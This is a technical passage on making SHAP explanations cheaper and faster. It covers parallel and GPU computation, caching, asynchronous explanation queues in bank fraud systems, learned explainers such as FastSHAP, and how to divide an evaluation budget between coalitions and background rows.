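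**Probabilities are harder to explain this way.** Counting patterns leaf by leaf works because the model's output is a sum of leaf values. A boosted classifier usually adds up its trees on the log-odds scale and then converts the total to a probability, which is not a sum of leaf values. TreeExplainer can explain probabilities directly, but SHAP's documentation says this requires the background version, so the running time again depends on the number of pairs. A random forest that averages its trees' probabilities doesn't have this problem.

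Preprocessing may also not be worth the time when there are only a few rows to explain. Nadel and Wettenstein note that PLTreeSHAP and the SHAP library may be faster on small datasets or very deep trees. With one row to explain, the number of pairs equals the number of background rows, and in Alibi's example the standard algorithm took only 2.5 seconds per prediction with all 30,000 background rows. An analyst who has checked that the software has not reduced the background to 100 rows can often explain a single prediction with the full background and no new algorithm.

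## Splitting the computation across cores, GPUs and machines

Counting the background rows once works only for tree models. For other models, an analyst can still get attributions sooner by running the same evaluations on several processors at once. In principle, this changes neither the attributions nor the total work, so it shortens the wait but doesn't necessarily lower the cost.

### What can run at the same time

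The toy model f = 2a + bc with two background rows needs 16 model evaluations. None depends on another's result, so 16 processors could do one each. A single program would then average the two outputs for each of the eight coalitions and calculate the attributions from those averages. Larger jobs can be split the same way.

| Work divided by | How to combine the results |
|---|---|
| Explained row | Put the explanations back in their original order |
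| Coalition | Collect all the values for a row, then apply the Shapley formula or fit the regression |
| Background row | Average the results, weighting each worker by its number of rows |
| Tree, or path within a tree | Add up the attributions |

Adaptive methods such as ShapleyOG are harder to divide because they need the results for one pair of coalitions before they can choose the next.

### One explained row per worker

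Splitting the work by the rows being explained is simplest because the workers never exchange results. Each worker gets a copy of the model and the background data and runs ordinary KernelSHAP. Alibi does this with Ray, an open-source framework for distributed Python programs. Workers may finish in any order, so Alibi numbers the batches and sorts the results at the end (Seldon, *alibi.utils.distributed*).

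Seldon's *distributed kernel shap adult lr* uses Alibi to explain 128 predictions of a logistic regression with 12 grouped features and 100 background rows. One process took 119.7 seconds, while two, three and four CPUs took 57.2, 41.7 and 36.8 seconds, so four CPUs were 3.3 times as fast as one. Seldon warns that these were not controlled measurements, and timing noise probably explains why two CPUs appear more than twice as fast as one.

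Hardware sits idle when there are too few rows. A 32-core server uses only one core to explain one applicant. It needs two rounds to explain 33 rows that take equally long, and 31 cores are idle in the second.

Large batches can have a similar effect. Chambers's *How Seldon's Alibi and Ray make Model Explainability Easy and Scalable* describes a test with 2,560 predictions on 32 virtual cores, in which sending each worker more rows at once made the job slightly slower. This was probably because some workers ran out of work while others were still busy with their last batch, though nobody checked this. Alibi's default is one row per batch.

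### GPUTreeShap

XGBoost's CPU version of TreeSHAP also divides the work by explained row, but this works poorly on a GPU. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all the active threads in a warp execute the same instruction. Threads that need a different instruction, or that finish early, have to wait for the others.

*GPUTreeShap* divides the work much more finely. The attributions from different leaves add up, so each path from the root to a leaf can be a separate task. A small group of threads handles each pair of a path and an explained row, with one thread for each feature on the path. If a path splits on the same feature several times, the program first merges the splits into one range, such as an age between 25 and 40. The threads then carry out TreeSHAP's EXTEND and UNWIND steps together, passing intermediate results directly to one another.

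Explaining even one row can now be split into many parallel tasks, one per leaf. One of the house-price models tested has 21,643 leaves.

But paths differ in length, and all the threads for one path must be in the same warp. Suppose five paths need 20, 15, 12, 10 and 7 threads. Giving each path its own 32-thread warp would use only 64 of 160 threads. Grouping them as 20 + 12 and 15 + 10 + 7 fills two warps exactly.

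Finding the best way to fit paths into warps is a bin-packing problem, which is hard to solve exactly. GPUTreeShap uses a standard approximation that takes the paths from longest to shortest and puts each one in the fullest warp that still has room for it. Without packing, only 10% to 30% of the threads had work. GPUTreeShap needs to pack each model only once, which took 1.6 seconds for the largest model, with 6.6 million paths.

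On models with 100 or more trees of depth 8 or 16, one NVIDIA V100 GPU explained 10,000 rows 13 to 19 times as fast as 40 CPU cores. On models with trees of depth 3, the GPU was little or no faster, because starting the GPU program took too long relative to the calculation. For the same reason, the CPUs were faster for fewer than about 180 rows on the house-price model with 21,643 leaves.

With a million rows, eight GPUs computed explanations for 1.2 million rows per second, close to eight times the rate of one GPU. The 40 CPU cores processed about 7,000 rows per second.

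GPUTreeShap's largest speedup for SHAP interaction values was 340-fold, which reduced a six-hour job to one minute. Part of this came from a better algorithm, which skips pairs of features that never occur on the same path. A CPU program could do that too.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP is faster than GPUTreeShap on GPUs, and *QuadraSHAP* (2026) introduces another method that was 2.5 to 12.7 times as fast as GPUTreeShap in 18 tests. This method also beat the GPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of them. Its largest lead over Quadrature-TreeSHAP was a factor of 62, for a tree with 16,384 leaves and ten rows to explain.

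### Preparing the hybrid rows once

Model-agnostic methods also waste computation because they often repeat the same preparation for every row they explain. Le Page, Dionysio and Boehm (2025) removed this repetition from permutation sampling in *Scalable Computation of Shapley Additive Explanations*. They built their version on Apache SystemDS, an open-source machine-learning system that can run on one machine or a cluster.

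The program draws the feature orders and background rows at the start and reuses them for every explained row. It stores the coalitions as a table of zeros and ones, called a mask, in which 1 means that a feature comes from the explained row. It sets those features' background values to zero in advance, so creating a hybrid row takes one multiplication and one addition per feature.

Suppose a coalition keeps only the third feature and the background row is (1, 2, 3). The mask is (0, 0, 1), and the prepared background row is (1, 2, 0). If the explained row is (5, 6, 7), multiplying it by the mask gives (0, 0, 7), and adding the prepared row gives (1, 2, 7). The next explained row needs only the multiplication and the addition.

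The program sends all the hybrid rows for one explained row to the model in a single batch, which takes a lot of memory. With 371 features, three feature orders and 100 background rows, each explained row has 222,600 hybrid rows. If they don't fit in memory, the program can process them in smaller batches.

On a 24-core server, Le Page and colleagues compared this method with the Python SHAP library's permutation explainer, using three feature orders and 100 background rows for both. SystemDS was about three times as fast for a logistic regression, up to 7.6 times for a support vector machine and up to 15 times for a neural network. The Python library was faster for small jobs, up to about 250 rows for the logistic regression.

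More cores account for only part of the improvement. Le Page and colleagues also tested two versions that divided the rows among the cores but repeated the preparation for each one. For the logistic regression, both were slower than the Python library. Preparation matters less when the model itself is slow, and for the neural network both were much faster than the library.

A cluster of eight such servers was up to 35 times as fast as the Python library on one server. For the support vector machine, the cluster explained 15,000 rows in under three minutes, while the Python library took more than 20 minutes to explain 2,500. But for the logistic regression, the cluster became faster than a single server running SystemDS only at around 15,000 rows.

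**Le Page and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between SystemDS and the Python library.** They explained 50 rows 100 times with each program, using ten feature orders, and compared the results with a much longer run of the library. For the logistic regression, the mean squared error was 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ for SystemDS and 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the library, or a typical error of 0.002 when the largest attributions were around 0.6. For the support vector machine, the typical error was somewhat higher for SystemDS (0.0050) than for the library (0.0044).

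Both programs' errors looked about ten times as large when measured against "exact" values for the logistic regression. Le Page and colleagues derived those values from the model's coefficients, which give attributions in log-odds, and then rescaled them to probabilities. Rescaling does not generally produce the Shapley values of the probability, so most of this gap probably arises because the programs were estimating a different quantity.

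### Waiting time and total cost

Starting Spark, the software that SystemDS uses to run on a cluster, took about 20 seconds, and adding servers does not shorten this. If a job takes 400 seconds on one server without Spark, and the cluster can divide that work perfectly, the job takes 20 + 400/n seconds on n servers.

| Servers | Waiting time | Speed-up | Total server time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 s | 1 | 400 s |
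| 2 | 220 s | 1.8 | 440 s |
| 8 | 70 s | 5.7 | 560 s |
| 40 | 30 s | 13.3 | 1,200 s |
| 100 | 24 s | 16.7 | 2,400 s |

Adding servers can make the job at most 20 times as fast, a limit given by Amdahl's law. A job that takes 20 seconds on one server would take 22.5 seconds on eight, so short jobs are better run on one machine.

Longer jobs use a cluster more efficiently because the fixed 20 seconds is a smaller share of their running time. Le Page and colleagues measured efficiency as the speed-up divided by the number of servers, and found it was close to 1 for the neural network with 10,000 rows but low for the much faster logistic regression. When they increased the number of rows in proportion to the number of servers, the running time stayed almost constant.

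The last column of the table shows the cost if the analyst pays for every server for the whole run. Going from one server to 40 cuts the wait by more than 90% but triples the bill. Hwang and colleagues' 24-hour run on one GPU might take an hour on 24 GPUs, but it would still use 24 GPU-hours. Faster hardware lowers the cost only if it speeds up the job by a larger factor than it raises the hourly price. For example, a GPU that is 15 times as fast as a 40-core server is cheaper if it costs less than 15 times as much per hour.

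### Caching repeated coalitions

Avoiding repeated evaluations reduces both the running time and the total computation. Permutation sampling often evaluates the same coalition more than once. For instance, the orders abc and bac both require evaluating {a, b}. Tang, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *CaSh* that nearly 15% of the evaluations in their permutation-sampling experiments were repeats.

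The program CaSh stores the value of a coalition the first time it occurs and looks it up afterwards. This reduced total computation time by 8% to 29%, depending on the sampling method. Caching doesn't affect the accuracy of the estimates, because evaluating the same coalition again would return the same value.

The saving depends on how often coalitions recur. A random order of d features contains exactly one coalition of each size, and all coalitions of that size are equally likely. The chance that a particular coalition of size s has appeared in N orders is therefore

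$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}}\right)^{N}$$

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses this reasoning to calculate how much of each new order is already in the cache. The table gives the result after 100 orders, excluding the empty and full coalitions.

| Features | Coalitions with one feature | Coalitions with half the features | Share of the next order already cached |
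|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 252 | 67% |
| 20 | 20 | 184,756 | 16% |
| 50 | 50 | 126 trillion | 4% |

With 20 or 50 features, nearly all repeated coalitions are very small or very large, because few coalitions of those sizes exist. CaSh therefore stores only these sizes and gives each stored coalition a fixed place in memory, which makes lookups faster than in an ordinary hash table. A table of every coalition of 50 features would need about 10¹⁵ entries.

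*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* estimates the running time with a cache as the number of distinct coalitions multiplied by the time per evaluation, plus the sampling overhead. If each evaluation takes only microseconds, that overhead can exceed the time the cache saves.

A cached value is valid only for the same explained row and background rows. If the program draws new background rows for each feature order, as Merrick and Taly do, reusing an old value removes some of the averaging that reduces sampling error. Dividing the work by explained row suits caching because each worker handles every coalition for its row and doesn't need to share its cache.

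Explainers for neural networks can also reuse computation. To compare an explained row with five background rows, the SHAP library's deep-learning explainer runs the network ten times, five of them on the same explained row. *ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) runs the network on the explained row only once and stores the network's intermediate outputs for the background rows. It reports latency improvements of up to 500% on four image classifiers.

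### Getting the same answer from every worker

Parallel runs can give different attributions if the workers don't use the same inputs. If each worker draws its own 100 background rows, two identical applicants could get different explanations because different workers handled them. The two closely ranked features in the earlier example would appear in a different order 43% of the time. Alibi avoids this by sending the same background to every worker.

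According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers*, Alibi starts every worker with the same random seed. The coalitions drawn for a row then depend on how many rows that worker has already explained, which can vary with the workers' speed. Two runs with the same seed may therefore give slightly different attributions, unless KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition. Deriving a separate seed from each row's identifier would prevent this. SystemDS avoids the problem by using the same feature orders for all rows.

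Seldon compared summary plots from sequential and parallel runs and found them identical. This is a weak test because small differences don't show in plots, and because the model was a logistic regression explained in log-odds, for which KernelSHAP has little sampling error.

When workers divide the coalitions of a single row, sharing a random seed is a serious mistake. If four workers each draw 500 coalitions from the same seed, they all draw the same 500. The resulting estimate takes 2,000 evaluations but is only as accurate as one from 500, and a standard error that treats all 2,000 draws as independent would be half its true size.

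**The last few digits of a Shapley value can vary between runs, even with identical inputs.** Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. GPUTreeShap's threads add their results to a shared total in the order they finish, which can change from run to run. The differences are normally far too small to matter, but they can change the order of two exactly tied features, so automated tests should allow a small tolerance. SystemDS limits the problem with Kahan addition, which tracks the rounding error and corrects for it as the sum grows.

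Some programs use lower precision to save time. *TT-FSI* (2026), which computes Shapley interactions, ran two to five times as fast on a GPU in single precision as in double. A competing method was no faster in single precision, because it spent most of its time moving data rather than doing arithmetic. Lower precision is risky for algorithms that magnify rounding errors, as the original TreeSHAP does on very deep trees.

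## Computing explanations before or after the prediction request

Even with many processors, an explanation can take longer to compute than an application can wait. A bank that must approve or block a card payment within 200 milliseconds can't run SHAP for ten seconds first. It can return the prediction immediately and compute the explanation afterwards, or it can do most of the computation in advance by training a second model to produce explanations.

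### Returning the prediction first

Asynchronous explanation has five steps:

1. The application runs the model and returns the prediction.
2. It stores the input exactly as the model received it, along with the prediction and the versions of the model and background data.
3. It adds a request for an explanation to a queue.
4. A worker, which is a separate program and often runs on another machine, takes the request and runs an ordinary explainer such as KernelSHAP.
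5. The worker saves the attributions, and the application shows them to whoever needs them.

The worker uses the same estimator, coalition budget and background rows as before, so the attributions are as accurate as if the user had waited. The total work is also the same, unless the system skips explanations that nobody requests.

In *ChequeMark*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a cheque-fraud system of this kind that they built at the Royal Bank of Canada. One service scores batches of business clients in two to three seconds. A separate worker checks the database every ten seconds and computes the SHAP values, which a language model then puts into plain English. The worker marks each explanation as pending, completed or failed and retries failures up to three times, so a failed explanation never delays the decision to hold a deposit. Xu and colleagues tested the service only on synthetic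 data and did not report how long the explanations took.

Explanations that are quick to compute don't need to be queued. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, analyse an XGBoost model that scores 4.2 million card transactions a day, with a limit of 200 milliseconds each. They expect TreeSHAP to take less than 50 milliseconds on the model's 250 trees of depth 6, so they recommend running it before the response. They base this estimate on typical running times, not on measurements from the bank's system.

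### How many workers the queue needs

Suppose a service makes 50 predictions a second, and each explanation takes one worker 2 seconds. Every second then adds 50 × 2 = 100 seconds of work, so the service needs at least 100 workers. With fewer, the backlog grows for as long as the load lasts.

| Workers | Explanations per second | Backlog after one hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
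| 100 | 50 | 0 | None |
| 90 | 45 | 18,000 | 7 minutes |
| 80 | 40 | 36,000 | 15 minutes |
| 50 | 25 | 90,000 | 1 hour |

The table assumes that requests arrive evenly. Real requests come in bursts, and exactly 100 workers would have no spare capacity to clear the resulting backlog.

A queue can still reduce the hardware needed when the load varies. If the 50 predictions a second arrive only during an eight-hour working day, 34 workers running 24 hours a day can finish all 1.44 million explanations before the next working day begins. The work still takes 800 worker-hours, and the last customers of the day wait more than 15 hours for their explanations.

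**Explaining only 5% of the predictions does reduce the work.** The queue then receives 2.5 requests a second, which take 5 seconds to compute in total, so the minimum falls from 100 workers to five. At 30 seconds per explanation, the average for most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, it would fall from 1,500 to 75. Mestre and colleagues' card system handles about 49 transactions a second, but at 50 milliseconds per explanation, TreeSHAP would keep fewer than three processors busy even if the bank explained every transaction.

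OCBC, a bank in Singapore, explains only selected predictions in its live system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* that the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100. The system runs TreeSHAP only for customers who score above the alert threshold or rank among a chosen number of top cases.

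TreeSHAP takes little compute, so most of the saving probably comes from the next step, in which a language model writes a summary of the ten largest attributions. This step takes 5.7 seconds per case, so 100 cases take less than ten minutes, while 25,000 would take about 40 hours.

If a customer complains months later, a bank may have to explain a prediction it originally left unexplained. It can do so only if it has kept everything the explainer needs.

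### When the explanation doesn't match the prediction

Delaying an explanation can make it inaccurate, because the model, the features or the background may change before the worker runs. For example, the toy model f = 2a + bc predicts 3 for a row of ones. With a row of zeros as background, the correct attributions for a, b and c are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If the bank replaces the model with f = a + 2bc before the worker reaches the request, the attributions become 1, 1 and 1. The new model also predicts 3, so neither rerunning it nor adding up the attributions reveals the mistake.

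Fraud models often use features that can change within minutes, such as the number of transactions in the past hour. A worker that looks up the count again later will explain a different input. ChequeMark fills in zeros when a client's history is missing, so a worker that fetched the history once it became available would explain a prediction the model never made.

Changing the background data causes a similar problem. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) compared explanations computed against only normal transactions with those computed against only fraudulent ones, and found that the choice affected the explanations for most models. A service that refreshes its background every night could therefore explain the same decision differently depending on when the worker ran, and checking the total wouldn't reveal this either.

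To prevent these mismatches, the worker has to load the stored input and the recorded versions of the model and background, not the latest ones. The record should also include the explainer's settings and software version, since the SHAP library's defaults have changed between releases. The bank must also keep the old model files and background rows, because the worker can't load files that have been deleted. Xu and colleagues recommend recording the model version with each prediction but had not yet deployed this.

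Another option is to explain each prediction immediately and store the result, which removes the delay in which a mismatch can arise. The demonstration system in aai-institute's *Explainability* attaches SHAP values to each prediction for this reason. However, the user has to wait for the explanation, and the system can't skip any.

### Reusing earlier explanations

A stored explanation is as good as a new one if the input, model, background and settings are identical. Reusing it for a merely similar input saves more computation but can introduce error.

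*Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusing a stored explanation only if the new input is close to the stored one, the model gives both the same prediction, and the explanation has a high enough fidelity score. If the model version has changed, the system must also verify the explanation again.

Similar inputs with the same prediction can need different explanations. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income above 50 or savings above 10, and the background is an applicant with neither. One applicant has an income of 51 and savings of 9, and another has an income of 49 and savings of 11. The lender approves both, but SHAP attributes the approval entirely to income for the first and entirely to savings for the second.

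**AdaptiveDeltaXAI reuses explanations for a slowly changing input.** *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) monitors data-centre sensors that produce a new reading and anomaly score every ten seconds. It explains why the score changed, using a gradient-based method instead of SHAP. It computes a fresh explanation when the score moves unusually far from its recent average, when the sensor readings change unusually fast, or when the last explanation is 60 readings old. Otherwise it shows the previous explanation, labelled as cached.

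On an NVIDIA T4 GPU, this reduced the average time per reading from 62.59 to 9.75 milliseconds, excluding the time to compute the anomaly score. The system computed fresh explanations for 17 of the 101 readings in this test. Over a full 48-hour simulation, it did so for 8.1% of temperature readings and 4.6% of power readings.

Batching the gradient calculations saved much more time than reusing explanations. Without batching, computing a fresh explanation for every reading took 2,626 milliseconds on average, 42 times as long as with it. Batching also avoids the risk of showing an outdated explanation. With batching, a single stream with ten seconds between readings hardly needs reuse, but reuse would let one GPU serve about 1,000 such streams instead of 160.

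Rajkumar and colleagues did not measure how far the reused explanations differed from fresh ones, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. They counted how many anomalies received at least one fresh explanation. In the simulation, 12 of 13 did, for both temperature and power. A simpler version of the scheduler covered every anomaly on three real servers but only 75% in another public dataset. Refreshing at regular intervals, with the same number of fresh explanations, covered 83% on the servers and 53% in the dataset.

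### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) introduced FastSHAP, which does most of its computation before any request arrives. It trains a neural network, called an explainer, that takes a row and returns all its attributions at once. This is known as amortised explanation because it spreads the computation used for training over many later explanations.

The obvious way to train an explainer would be to show it thousands of rows with their correct Shapley values, but computing those values is the expensive step that it should replace. FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression instead. KernelSHAP fits a separate set of coefficients for each row, while FastSHAP trains one network to produce the coefficients for every row. It minimises

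$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,y,S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where x is a random training row, y is a random class, S is a coalition drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities, and θ stands for the network's weights. At each step, the network proposes attributions for a row, and the training program compares their sum over the coalition with the coalition's actual value. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference.

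The attributions also have to add up to the right total, so FastSHAP can divide any shortfall equally among the features. If the network returns 1.8, 0.5 and 0.4 for the toy model, they total 2.7 instead of 3, and the correction gives 1.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The second value is less accurate than before, but the squared distance from the correct 2, 0.5 and 0.5 falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction brings the attributions as a whole closer to the Shapley values.

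With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible explainer returns exact Shapley values. In practice, an explainer has some error, and rerunning it can't reveal that error.

By default, FastSHAP also changes the quantity being estimated. It uses another network, called a surrogate, to predict the model's output when some features are hidden. The surrogate needs one evaluation per coalition instead of one per background row, but it approximates the conditional value function rather than the marginal one. FastSHAP can also use the marginal function, and was similarly accurate with it on a bank marketing dataset.

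**Training takes far longer than explaining.** Jethani and colleagues timed the methods on two image datasets, dividing each image into 196 regions and using one NVIDIA V100 GPU. All times are in minutes.

| Method | Training, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 images, CIFAR-10 | Training, Imagenette | 1,000 images, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 694 | 0.04 | 146 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | – | 454 | – | 1,090 |
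| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 362 | 460 | 73 | 586 |

For a single batch of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FastSHAP takes longer than KernelSHAP when training time is included. It becomes faster after about 1,530 images for CIFAR-10 and about 135 for Imagenette. A company that retrains its model also has to retrain the explainer, since the old explainer would still explain the old model.

On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per row to match FastSHAP's accuracy, slightly below KernelSHAP's recommended budget of 2d + 2,048 for d features. The best sampling method, permutation sampling with each order also run in reverse, needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP is therefore about as accurate as an ordinary sampling run. Sampling methods can be made more accurate with a larger budget, but FastSHAP would need more training or a better network.

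Jethani and colleagues could not compute correct Shapley values for images, so they tested whether each method found the regions that mattered to the classifier. Removing FastSHAP's top-ranked regions reduced accuracy faster than removing those of any other method. When they started with an empty image and added the top-ranked regions first, KernelSHAP with the surrogate did better than FastSHAP. The image version of FastSHAP did not force its attributions to add up to the prediction, so they may not.

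### Later learned explainers

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found that an explainer can learn from noisy estimates of the Shapley values that take little computation. In the two-row background example, estimates for b from one random row are noisy but average 0.25, the correct value. A network that minimises squared error over many such cases learns that average, although the noise slows training. With the mean row as background, the estimates are biased and the network learns the wrong value, 0.375.

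Covert and colleagues tested this on images with 196 regions. Their explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 coalitions per image, although it was trained on estimates that used about a tenth as many. With equal total computation, including training, it had lower error than KernelSHAP for datasets of 250 to 10,000 images. It was about as accurate as FastSHAP, so the main change is a simpler training method that works with any unbiased estimator.

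Learned explainers can be accurate on average but still explain unusual rows poorly. *Selective Explanations* (2024) estimates which explanations are likely to be poor and combines those with new sampling estimates. This improved the worst explanations in tests on two language models and several tabular datasets. An analyst could use the same approach to send only the doubtful rows to an asynchronous queue.

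The attributions a network learns also depend on its design. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series models, trains a network with FastSHAP's objective. The network initially had no information about position in the series, so it learned only the average attribution until the researchers added position as an input.

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) presents ShapPFN, a model that produces the prediction and the attributions together. It computes a baseline and a contribution for each feature, then adds them to get the prediction, so the explanation always comes from the same model and input as the prediction. Explaining 50 rows took an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP, and the attributions closely matched KernelSHAP's (R² of 0.96). The comparison covered only datasets with few features, and KernelSHAP's time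 ranged from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

ShapPFN replaces the model a company already uses, so it can't explain that model. Its average ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, was 0.848, the same as that of an otherwise similar model without built-in explanations. TabPFN v2, a leading model of this type, scored 0.872.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) needs no access to the model. It learns from synthetic datasets how Shapley values relate to inputs and predictions, then estimates them for new data. This could help an outside auditor, but the method can't distinguish two models that compute the same predictions from different features. If features b and c are always equal in the data, a model that uses only b and one that uses only c can give identical predictions. ExplainerPFN would then have to give them the same attributions, even though their marginal Shapley values differ.

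## Dividing a compute budget and checking the error

Queuing explanations gives an ordinary explainer more time, but the number of model evaluations per explained row is still limited. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) notes that KernelSHAP needs at least n × m evaluations to explain a row with n coalitions and m background rows. On a fixed budget, using more coalitions therefore means using fewer background rows.

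### The best split

The variance of the coalition error is roughly proportional to 1/n and that of the background error to 1/m, so the total is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac{A}{n}+\frac{B}{m}$$

A measures how much the attribution depends on which coalitions KernelSHAP draws, and B measures how much it depends on the background rows. B is the square of s, the standard deviation of the single-row attributions.

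With a budget of C = n × m evaluations, the variance is A/n + Bn/C. It is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives n = √(AC/B) and m = √(BC/A), so the best ratio n/m is A/B. The table shows some ways to divide 10,000 evaluations, using the invented values A = 4 and B = 1.

| Coalitions | Background rows | Coalition variance | Background variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
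| 100 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.104 |

The last split has 2.6 times the variance of the best one. An analyst with a ten-feature model could easily end up with this split by insisting on an "exact" run, because evaluating all 1,024 coalitions would leave enough of the budget for only nine background rows.

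A rough estimate of A/B is enough to split the budget, because using twice or half the best number of coalitions adds only 25% to the variance.

The lowest possible variance is 2√(AB/C), so halving the standard error takes 16 times as many evaluations. For example, going from 10,000 to 160,000 evaluations lowers the standard error from 0.2 to 0.1.

The formula omits a mixed term, D/(nm), which arises because the effect of choosing particular coalitions varies between background rows. It also overstates the coalition error when n is close to 2ᵈ, since evaluating every coalition removes that error. A and B differ between features and between explained rows. When the main concern is the order of two features, the relevant A and B are those of the difference between their attributions.

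No published benchmark seems to vary the number of coalitions and background rows together for KernelSHAP. Hwang and colleagues increased the background to as many as 1,600 rows but kept the coalition budget at 256 or 1,024, depending on the dataset.

### A fresh background row for each coalition

In KernelSHAP's design, the best split of 10,000 evaluations contains only 200 coalitions and 50 background rows. The alternative is to draw 10,000 coalitions and evaluate each on its own randomly drawn background row. The variance is then approximately

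$$\frac{A+B+D}{C}$$

The mixed term matters here because the regression now compares coalitions evaluated on different background rows. Sharing rows cancels much of that noise, so D can be far larger than A or B. But even with D = 95, fresh rows would give a variance of 0.01 in the example, compared with 0.0495 for the best shared design. Under this approximation, fresh rows are never worse for the same number of evaluations, and halving the typical error takes four times the budget instead of 16 times.

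Covert and Lee used this idea to speed up SAGE and Shapley effects (how much each input contributes to the variance of a model's output). They paired each coalition with a random data row instead of averaging over the dataset, which was too slow to run to convergence. They didn't test the method on SHAP's background rows, but the algebra is the same.

For Shapley effects, *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (2018) proves that, on a fixed budget, the variance is lowest with one draw per feature order and as many orders as possible. If each of M orders averages N draws, the variance has the form (a + b/N)/M. If the budget MN is fixed at C, this equals (aN + b)/C, which is smallest when N is 1.

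Two experiments on related problems had similar results. *Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks* (2024) divided a fixed budget among four levels of sampling, and the error rose with the share given to the innermost level. The best of the ratios tested was 6:3:6:1, where the last number is the innermost level's share.

*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) comes closest to the missing benchmark. It draws random versions of an uncertain dataset, treats each as a separate game and estimates that game's Shapley values by sampling permutations. It varied the number of games and the number of sampling iterations per game. Increasing either made the average Shapley values more stable, but adding games had the larger effect.

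The SHAP library's SamplingExplainer already samples the background. The documentation recommends it as an alternative to KernelSHAP for large background datasets, because it can take the whole training set without averaging over every row.

The approach also works for grouped features. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) samples coalitions and background rows together, using 512 to 16,384 draws. It compares estimates from 50 runs with values computed on all the rows. The number of features in the model made little difference to the relative error.

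### Estimating A and B in a pilot

An analyst who keeps the shared design can estimate A and B by changing one source of randomness at a time:

1. Keep the same background rows and run KernelSHAP several times with different coalition seeds. Multiply the variance between runs by n to estimate A.
2. Keep the same coalitions and draw new background rows for each run. Multiply the variance between runs by m to estimate B.

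Suppose the pilot uses 100 coalitions and 25 background rows, and both variances are 0.04. Then the estimate of A is 100 × 0.04 = 4 and the estimate of B is 25 × 0.04 = 1. The mixed term makes both estimates slightly too high, by D/25 for A and D/100 for B. These errors grow as the pilot shrinks, so a very small pilot can give misleading estimates.

Ten runs of each kind take 50,000 evaluations per explained row, five times the budget in the example, so the pilot is worthwhile only if its result is applied to many other rows. A pilot on 20 rows takes a million evaluations, or 1% of a job that explains 10,000 rows with 10,000 evaluations each.

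**The coalition seed may not work**, as happened with the Python library in Hwang and colleagues' German Credit runs. Runs meant to vary only the background would then vary the coalitions too, and their variance would be about 0.08 instead of 0.04. The analyst can check this by running the same explanation twice with the same seed and background. If the results differ, the analyst can still estimate B by subtraction. The background rows are easy to hold fixed, and runs with them fixed give the coalition variance, 0.04. Subtracting this from 0.08 leaves 0.04 for the background.

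Resampling can replace the repeated runs for A. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) describes a bootstrap, which the R package shapr appears to use. The bootstrap resamples the already evaluated coalitions with replacement, recalculates the KernelSHAP weights and repeats the estimate, so it needs no further model evaluations. For B, the analyst can compute the variance of the single-row attributions if the software keeps them.

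### Checking a cheaper setting

The variance formula helps the analyst choose a setting, but to tell whether the resulting explanations are good enough, the analyst needs to compare them with a much more accurate calculation.

1. **Choose the rows to explain.** A random sample of 200 is a reasonable start. If 10% of explanations are wrong, a sample of this size estimates the failure rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. Rare but important cases, such as applicants near the approval threshold, may need a separate sample.
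2. **Compute a reference** with the full background and as many coalitions as possible.
3. **Compute the reference again** with a different coalition seed, unless it covers every coalition.
4. **Run the cheaper settings**, varying coalitions and background rows together. For example, 128, 512 and 2,048 coalitions combined with 25, 100 and 400 background rows make nine settings.
5. **Repeat each setting** with at least five seeds.
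6. **Compare every run with the reference**, using the size of the errors, top-k agreement and the number of sign changes.
7. **Confirm the chosen setting on new rows.** The best of nine settings may have looked good partly by luck.

At the speed of Hwang and colleagues' credit-data run, computing the reference with 1,024 coalitions and all 36,000 training rows would take almost an hour per explained row, or eight days for 200 rows. A random background of 5,000 rows would cut the total to a little over a day, but the second reference would then need a new background sample as well as new coalitions. For tree models, WOODELF makes the full background practical.

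Computing the reference twice shows how accurate it is. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations for spatiotemporal models, does this whenever there are more than 12 features or groups. It calls the difference between the two references the grading error floor and doesn't interpret any smaller difference between methods. The floor rose with the number of features or groups.

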